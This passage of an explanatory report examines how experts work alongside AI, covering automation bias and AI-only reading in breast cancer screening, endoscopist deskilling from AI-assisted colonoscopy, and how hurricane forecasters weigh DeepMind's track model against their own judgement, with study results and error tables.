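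Most of these corrections removed false alarms, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (81%) than with a colleague (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second reader could remove. Before the experiment, all four radiologists read a page about the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes. This may have made them more sceptical, but the experiment had no group without the briefing for comparison.

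The paper on the NHS experiment suggests that suppliers should set thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false warning. It also suggests avoiding more marks, because examinations with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. These aims conflict, since a lower threshold produces more marks.

### Why the trial went well

MASAI most likely succeeded despite automation bias because its AI missed far fewer cancers than the AI in the NHS laboratory experiment, which missed 14 of the 40 (35%). The table applies the experiment's 32-point fall in sensitivity to AI systems with different miss rates. The last column shows how much readers would need to improve on the cancers the AI catches to break even.

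| Cancers the AI misses | Loss in overall sensitivity | Improvement needed on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11 points | 17 points |
| 20% | 6 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 2 points | 2 points |

The overall result can therefore be good even when automation bias is strong. In the interim analysis of MASAI, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had scored 10, and only six had scored 7 or less. These figures make the AI look better than it is because they leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed. Earlier studies of the same version found that only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, although some of the others may not have been visible to anyone.

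Concentrating the cancers in a smaller group of examinations may also have helped the radiologists find them. Gommers quotes two researchers who say that people often miss what they rarely find. In ordinary screening, radiologists in the trial found about one cancer per 200 examinations. Among examinations that scored 10, they found one per 14, and two people looked at each.

Laboratory conditions differ from clinical work in other ways. In the study where AI lowered sensitivity by 7%, radiologists working without AI caught more cancers and raised more false alarms than the original screening radiologists had on the same examinations. They knew that their readings would not determine whether any woman was recalled. Effects measured in such experiments may be larger or smaller in a clinic.

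These findings don't rule out automation bias among the MASAI radiologists. Lång and colleagues argue that any bias did no apparent harm because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. But that rate would only reveal radiologists who followed wrong warnings, not those whom a low score had wrongly reassured. Breaking down interval cancers by risk score and reviewing the original images again would be a better test.

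The balance could also change over time. The increase in cancers found grew from 20% at the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much, and a trial with 20 months of enrolment is too short to rule that out.

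### Should AI clear low-risk examinations alone?

A person read every examination in MASAI. Some radiologists now question whether this is a good use of their time. The interim results show how unevenly the cancers were spread (the last column assumes 50 readings an hour):

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | 102 hours |
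| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 7 or less, radiologists would have made about two-thirds fewer readings than they did with AI support. They would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, which is still 6.0 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. Radiologists could also use the saved time to find cancers elsewhere. At the rate in the meta-analysis of double reading, giving 30,464 ordinary examinations a second reading would find about 13 more.

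Reading low-risk examinations also leads to false alarms. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. The other 1,885 had further tests but did not have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that automatically clearing every examination tagged "normal" would reduce recalls by 15% compared with ordinary reading, while the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher.

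Some evidence suggests that AI alone can match radiologists. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone was on par with two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. The study's senior author, Fredrik Strand, said AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past NHS examinations. With 39 months of follow-up, the system's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and its specificity was about one percentage point lower.

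The most serious objection is that the estimates of harm count only cancers that a radiologist found. Six cancers among 30,464 women is a minimum, because a cancer missed by both the AI and the single reader would appear later as an interval cancer. Newer software does not necessarily solve this. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an updated version of Transpara gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

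Conditions can also change unnoticed. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites, its scores no longer matched those from the past examinations, and the threshold needed recalibrating. If nobody reads the cleared examinations, such a change could affect thousands of women before interval cancers reveal it. A programme would need to have a random sample of the cleared examinations read, as in weld inspection, and monitor how many women fall into each risk group.

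Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. In the MASAI interim analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. An AI-only route would therefore have to send anyone with symptoms to a person, whatever their score.

According to Gommers, the European Commission's breast cancer guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening examination, so even MASAI's single reading departs from them. Germany's binding national guideline also requires two. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel sees AI-supported reading as part of the future of screening, but the panel's main evidence is MASAI, where radiologists read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace human double reading, after an assessment of the risks and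 the law.

Vara's software is certified in Europe to assist radiologists, which does not establish that it is fit to issue final results without them. That would be a different intended use and would need its own validation. The case for letting AI clear examinations alone is strong enough to justify a randomised trial but not yet routine use, because existing studies have mostly simulated this step. In such a trial, radiologists would leave some low-risk examinations unread, and researchers would compare interval cancers between the groups.

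### Who may read alone

MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read the single-reader examinations. Fifteen of the 16 met this condition, and 12 of them read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Lång and colleagues expect that the qualification for single reading with AI will need revising, because less experienced readers might do worse. PRAIM set no minimum experience beyond what the German programme required, but radiologists had to complete training on the tags and alerts before using the AI. In Germany, a head radiologist must also take part in the meeting that decides on suspicious cases.

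Years of experience and numbers of readings are useful but incomplete measures. The NHS readers were highly experienced and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. In an editorial on that experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing trainees for automation bias, according to AuntMinnie. (Whether specialists lose their unaided skill is a separate question, which researchers have studied in colonoscopy.)

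Routine screening results are a poor measure of how well a radiologist reads low-risk examinations. At the rate in MASAI, a radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year with AI scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer, so a year without any could be due to poor attention or chance. To test readers, programmes could mix in past examinations with known cancers that the AI had scored too low. With 30 such examinations a year, a reader who found 12 of the cancers would stand out from one who found 21.

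## Colonoscopy: whether specialists keep the skill to work without AI

A specialist who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. In medicine, the most direct evidence on this skill loss comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can remove them during the examination.

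### How the AI works and how hospitals score doctors

The AI analyses the same live video that the doctor watches. When something on the screen resembles the polyps in its training images, the AI draws a box around it, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor then looks more closely and decides whether to remove it.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, compares AI detection software to a second observer and reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, explain that some missed polyps appear on the screen unnoticed, while others never come into view. The software can draw a box around a polyp on the screen, but the doctor still has to steer the camera to bring the others into view.

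Doctors cannot count the adenomas they missed, so hospitals measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. If two doctors see similar patients and one has a much lower rate, that doctor is probably missing adenomas. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%.

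The rate is a rough measure. A patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. The rate also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study described next, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

### What the Polish study compared

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

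| Period | AI | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main result is the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Both figures come from examinations that the same doctors did without AI. In the later period, the doctors still used AI on other days, so the study doesn't show what happens after a hospital removes it.

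A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI had partly caused it.

However, the detection rate with AI on was also lower than before the AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. According to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 randomised trials, the system used in Poland raises the detection rate by about 26% in relative terms. That would have raised the earlier rate of 28.4% to about 36%. Something may therefore have reduced detection both with and without AI. Doctors may have become less careful, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

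### Other explanations for the fall

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. A drop of five to ten percentage points in the share of patients aged 60 or over would explain only one or two points of the fall in the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for sex, age (under 60, or 60 and over) and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could have missed an important difference.

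Such a difference is plausible because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped doing screening examinations. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, so they could not check whether doctors had started to hurry.

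The date determined whether AI was on, so the doctors probably did not save easier cases for days without it. This reduces bias only in the comparison between days with and without AI in the later period. The comparison with the earlier period was not randomised and had no control group of centres that never introduced AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The men's drop was small enough to be chance, and the women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Each doctor performed only about 40 examinations per period on average, too few to tell whether the five women lost skill or had an unusual run of patients.

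Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argue that real skill loss should also have reduced other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change. If the doctors did lose skill, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to be sure.

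Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than proving one, in a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) and others. That description seems right, and the study gives good reason to run a randomised trial in which some doctors would start using AI several months before others and researchers would compare how well both groups perform without it.

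### Later studies of experienced doctors

A Norwegian study tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

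| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

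The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase, and the Polish results with a reduction of 11% to 47%. A 20% reduction would fit both, although the studies measured different things.

Evidence from a Japanese hospital is more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 examinations over three years, with AI in half of the rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that it took place at a single centre and that its authors included developers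 of the AI.

Evidence from other specialties is thinner. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that, after using AI, staff who plan how to aim radiotherapy at a tumour became less sharp at planning by hand and checking plans. The evidence comes from interviews and an informal exercise in which a couple of planners made a plan from scratch. The study has no measurement from before the AI arrived, so it shows that staff are worried, but not how much skill they lost. In a review of clinical reasoning and AI, Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

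### Trainees who may never gain the skill

An experienced doctor's earlier results provide a baseline, but a trainee has none. Researchers therefore need to compare trainees who learned with AI to those who learned without it.

Orzeszko and colleagues compared six doctors in Poland, three trained with AI and three without, on each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easy to overlook, and spent about a minute longer looking. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

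If AI prevented trainees from learning, one would expect the opposite result, but six doctors are too few to settle the matter, even with 6,000 patients, because doctors differ for many reasons besides training. If detection rates had a standard deviation of about five percentage points between doctors, two groups of three would differ by this much about one time in five even if AI had no effect.

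Experiments outside medicine give more cause for concern. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had solved problems with AI did worse and gave up more often when they no longer had it.

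AI that draws a box around a polyp does much less of the learner's work than AI that writes code or solves a problem. A trainee endoscopist still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it, and a laboratory later confirms whether it was an adenoma. The box may therefore work partly as feedback. But trainees who always learn with boxes may never practise finding the polyps that the AI does not mark. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, raises the same concern but found no direct evidence of skill loss in that field.

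### Learning the wrong habits

A doctor may also keep the ability to recognise polyps but start to search differently. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less across the screen and mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that doctors will wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. The experiment measured behaviour with AI on, so it cannot show whether the habit persists when the AI is off.

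Another concern is that the boxes AI draws around tiny polyps may distract doctors from dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, raises this possibility because doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI. But invasive cancers are often large and hard to overlook, and the researchers matched the patients rather than assigning them at random. The twofold difference may therefore mean that more patients in the group without AI had cancer to begin with.

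Doctors may also learn to ignore the AI's boxes. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, which suggests that general tiredness did not cause the decline.

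These habits would need different remedies from a loss of skill. Fewer false alerts might help a doctor who has stopped looking around the screen, but more practice at recognising polyps would not.

### Keeping the skill

Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" to deskilling. Even so, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills.

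**Scheduled work without AI** is the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes restoring lost practice as the simplest remedy in principle. But the Polish doctors already performed 47% of their examinations without AI in the later period, so if AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

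Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, feedback on their unaided results might help more than extra practice.

**Periodic testing** would at least reveal a problem. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend monitoring detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced. They suggest that a hospital might need a period without AI to measure how AI has affected its doctors. If the results are bad, the hospital could stop using the system.

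The detection rate is a better measure of a whole department's skill than of one doctor's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. A doctor who performs 200 a year without AI would take about four years to reach 820. As in breast screening, testing doctors on past cases that the AI got wrong would be faster, but recorded videos would not show how well a doctor steers the camera.

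Simulator training could let doctors practise on rare or difficult growths without risk to patients. None of the studies above measured whether it preserves doctors' ability to find growths without AI.

The remedy with the clearest measured benefit was a change to the AI, tested in school mathematics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI did better in practice but worse afterwards without it. A tutor designed to support learning largely removed the harm. A similar system for trainee endoscopists might mark a polyp only after the trainee has had a few seconds to find it, but someone would need to test whether this helps.

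### When skill loss matters

Losing some skills does little harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over time, the technology improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

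Whether patients are worse off when doctors lose skill at colonoscopy depends largely on how often the AI is available and how much it helps. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. If the AI works in 95% of examinations, the overall rate is about 32%, so patients are better off on average despite the loss of skill. The overall rate would fall to the original 28% if the AI worked in only about 55% of examinations. The hospital could also postpone some examinations when the AI fails, though some patients might object because they had already taken laxatives to prepare.

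The Polish figures do not fit this hopeful example, because detection was lower than before AI was introduced, even when doctors were using it. If AI caused the drop, it would matter even in a hospital where the system never failed. Hospitals should therefore compare their results with AI to their results before it, as well as check what doctors can do alone.

A higher adenoma detection rate may not prevent more cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer. Finding more tiny adenomas would not make up for missing a few dangerous growths.

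Skill loss is most dangerous when the doctor is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor can easily tell when the system has failed and knows to take more care, but nothing on the screen shows that the AI has missed a flat growth. Doctors therefore most need to keep the skills that the AI cannot replace, such as bringing the whole bowel into view and recognising the kinds of growth it tends to miss.

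## Hurricane forecasting: what an expert adds to a more accurate model

Hurricane forecasters learn within days how far off a forecast was, whereas doctors may never find out which growths they missed. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes its forecast errors every year. These figures now show that an AI model from Google DeepMind often predicts a storm's path more accurately than the NHC's forecasters, even though the forecasters can see the model's output before making their own predictions.

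### How forecasters build the official forecast

While a storm is active, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The forecaster has about three hours to prepare each one.

The forecaster first establishes where the storm is and how strong, using satellites and sometimes aircraft that fly into it, then compares the models. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists more than 40 models and blends. Physics-based models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, statistical models rely on how past storms behaved, and the new AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data.

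Physics-based models are often too slow for the forecast deadline. The main American one, the Global Forecast System (GFS), finishes its noon run at about 4 pm, an hour after the noon forecast is due. Software therefore takes the 6 am run and adjusts it so that its prediction for noon matches the storm's observed position and strength.

Forecasters also use blends of several models. Some are simple averages, while HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and corrects their usual biases. The forecaster then decides which models to trust for the current storm and how far to move from the previous forecast. For Tropical Storm Imelda in 2025, a National Hurricane Center forecaster chose a track between those of the American and European physics-based models. The chosen track was closest to DeepMind's, but with the storm moving slightly more slowly.

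NHC began using AI models in its forecasts in late June 2025, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). That month, Google DeepMind (2025) had released an experimental model that produced 50 possible scenarios for each storm. By June 2026, NHC had added DeepMind's forecast to its simple averages for track, strength and the size of the wind field. The track average has six members, so DeepMind's model gets only a sixth of the weight when all six are available. HCCA's list of inputs did not include DeepMind's model. Forecasters who thought the model deserved more weight had to use their own judgement to give it more.

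### How accurately the model predicts track

*WeatherNext* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then evaluated it on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which the company equates with about a decade of ordinary progress. DeepMind published the results in *Nature* in August 2026.

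That test compared the model with other models on past storms. The Center's own figures are more useful here because they compare it with official forecasts made in real time. The table shows average track errors for 2025 from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 km):

| Forecast length | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
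|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's for the first three days, but the official forecast was slightly better at five. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage grew with time, reaching 27% at four days. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones. Many of these were made six hours apart for the same storm, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

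DeepMind's advantage continued in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. He used figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, that cover Atlantic and Pacific forecasts up to 6 September. The 30% probably describes the Pacific better than the Atlantic, because the Atlantic had no hurricane until October and the Pacific had a record number during the year.

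NHC still states on its model page that its official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. The 2025 track results contradict this at most forecast lengths.

Forecasters also produce the reference data used to train models and score forecasts. After each season, NHC specialists draw a "best track" for every storm, smoothing out brief wobbles in its path. For a strong hurricane, the best track can differ from the observed position by five to ten miles. That difference hardly matters in a five-day forecast, but it is a large part of the typical 12-hour forecast error of about 20 nautical miles.

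### Storm strength is a closer contest

A storm's path depends mainly on large air currents, while its strength depends on processes near its centre that are too small for many models to represent. Average errors for maximum wind speed in 2025 were much closer than those for track (in knots, or nautical miles per hour):

| Forecast length | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
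|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model and the forecasters were about level in the Atlantic, and the forecasters were better in the eastern Pacific. In Lowry's 2026 comparison, DeepMind's strength forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but HCCA's were the most accurate. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida that October, followed the same pattern. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The Center's blended forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength.

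Strength errors can rise even when forecasters have not got worse, so NHC compares its errors with those of a simple statistical baseline that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of similar storms. Across all Atlantic forecasts for 2025, the official five-day error was 20.4 knots, up from an average of 13.6 over the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because the storms were harder to predict. The official forecasts were 46% better than the baseline, up from 32% over the previous five years.

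AI models differ greatly in how well they predict a hurricane's strength. One from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted tracks well in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* explains that the model's grid is too coarse for a storm's core and that its training smooths out the strongest winds. The model's developers have built a second model to correct the error. DeepMind's model also has a coarse grid, but its developers included recorded storm strengths in the training data. A forecaster who knows this can use the ECMWF model's track and disregard its wind speeds.

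The hardest storms to forecast are those that strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which forecasters call rapid intensification. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts correctly predicted more of these episodes than the models NHC compared them with, and did better on a score that also penalises false alarms. DeepMind's model was available for only part of that period. In 2025 its set of scenarios was the best guide to rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter range.

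### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

A forecaster who is less accurate than a model can still improve on its forecasts if their errors are different enough. Suppose neither has a consistent bias, and the model's typical error is 70 miles while the forecaster's is 100, about the same ratio as in Lowry's five-day comparison.

How much a forecaster can add to a more accurate model depends on the correlation between their errors. In an example where the model's typical error is 70 miles and the forecaster's is 100, a correlation of 0.5 means that when the model puts a storm 70 miles too far west, the forecaster puts it on average 50 miles too far west (0.5 × 100). Moving the model's forecast slightly towards the forecaster's will then usually bring it closer to the truth. If the correlation is 0.7, the forecaster's position is on average also 70 miles too far west, so moving towards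 it gains nothing.

The general rule follows from the average squared error of a blend. Let *m* be the model's typical error, *f* the forecaster's, *r* the correlation and *w* the weight on the forecaster. (Typical error here means the square root of the average squared error.) The blend's average squared error is:

(1 − *w*)²*m*² + *w*²*f*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rmf*

When *w* is very small, this is approximately *m*² − 2*wm*(*m* − *rf*). The blend therefore beats the model only if *m* is greater than *rf*, which means that the correlation has to be below *m*/*f*, the smaller error divided by the larger. The best weight is:

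*w* = *m*(*m* − *rf*) / (*m*² + *f*² − 2*rmf*)

With errors of 70 and 100 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1,400 / 7,900, or about 0.18. The table shows the results for other correlations:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the forecaster | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 57 miles | 61 miles |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 65 miles | 69 miles |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 68 miles | 74 miles |
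| 0.7 | 0 | 70 miles | 79 miles |

The gain at a correlation of 0.5 is less than two miles, and a forecaster who gives their own forecast and the model's equal weight makes the result four miles worse. A forecaster with useful knowledge therefore also has to know how little weight to give it. Giving it too much is one way a combination can do worse than the better of its two members, as combinations often did in the pooled experiments on people and AI.

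The same rule applies to adding a weaker model to a blend. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says AI and physics-based models make different types of error, which is a good reason to keep both. But their errors are not completely independent, because DeepMind's model starts from the ECMWF system's estimate of the current weather, and its developers trained it partly on data from a physics-based model.

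NHC's forecasters also share DeepMind's errors because they consult its output. If the forecaster in the example issues a track halfway between the model's and their own, the official error is 74 miles, and its correlation with the model's error rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. The official forecast scores worse than the model even though the forecaster knew something useful. NHC's poorer track scores therefore do not prove that its forecasters have nothing to add. They may be giving too much weight to older models or to their own previous forecast.

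To find out, NHC could ask forecasters to record a track before they see DeepMind's, as radiologists in the screening studies had to read the images before seeing the AI's marks. It could then calculate the correlation and the best weight for different kinds of storm. It would also need to check for bias. In 2025 the official five-day forecasts placed Atlantic storms on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with 11 over the previous five years.

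### Departing from the models

Forecasters were right to reject the GFS model's track for Hurricane Melissa, which killed 45 people in Jamaica in October 2025. The model kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and its average five-day error was more than 500 miles, according to Lowry, quoted in Gizmodo. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that four days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and its forecast position was off by 11 nautical miles.

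DeepMind deserves some of the credit. Its track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better, so forecasters who rejected the GFS had a strong alternative.

The strength forecasts are better evidence of human judgement. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, NHC predicted 125 knots over western Jamaica. The storm came ashore with winds of 160 knots. Even so, official forecasts of Melissa's strength up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those from every model NHC used, including DeepMind's.

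Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, comes closest to the opposite case. Its expected path shifted well to the east during the last three days. DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller than NHC's, so forecasters would have done better on average by following the model. However, DeepMind's forecasts shifted erratically before settling on the eastward trend, while NHC's moved steadily. Franklin thought NHC's forecast had found the right track faster.

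A single storm can make forecasters' departures from the model look better or worse than they are. The 2025 average for the eastern Pacific is stronger evidence against those departures. Over 66 forecasts, the average error in the official four-day position was 21 nautical miles larger than that of DeepMind's model. Forecasters could have avoided the extra error by copying the model, but they could not have known that early in the model's first season.

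### Unusual storms and faulty inputs

Averages also give little guidance on storms unlike those in the training data. In September 2025, Imelda formed close to a larger storm, Hurricane Humberto, and each could affect the other's path. The models split into two groups, one of which predicted that Imelda would come much closer to the US coast. When models split this way, averaging their tracks can produce a middle track that is unlikely according to every model.

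NHC's early forecasts put Imelda too close to the coast. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* notes that DeepMind's track forecasts did very well overall, as did those of the UK Met Office model, which was among the models that took the storm farther east. Human forecasters therefore don't necessarily do better than models when a storm is unusual.

The specialists may have helped most by collecting better data. They sent a research jet around both storms on the same flight, which NHC had never done before. This gave the models more observations to start from. Better inputs help every model and do not require the forecaster to guess which one is wrong.

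Forecasters also have to notice when a model has started from an inaccurate picture of the storm. ECMWF reports that large errors in the estimate of Melissa's current strength affected its short-range predictions. The adjustment that makes late model runs usable can correct a simple difference in position or wind speed, but it cannot show that the storm's core has begun to reorganise since the run started. Brown told AFP that a model does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, and for this reason considers the specialist more important than ever.

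Forecasters have a harder time judging when to distrust an AI model than a physics-based one. With a physics-based model, they may be able to trace a strange prediction to an error such as a weather system the model put in the wrong place. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that meteorologists are uncomfortable with not knowing why DeepMind's model gets the right answer. Until they can find out, their best guide is the model's record on similar storms, which will be short for rare situations.

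### Warnings and advice to emergency managers

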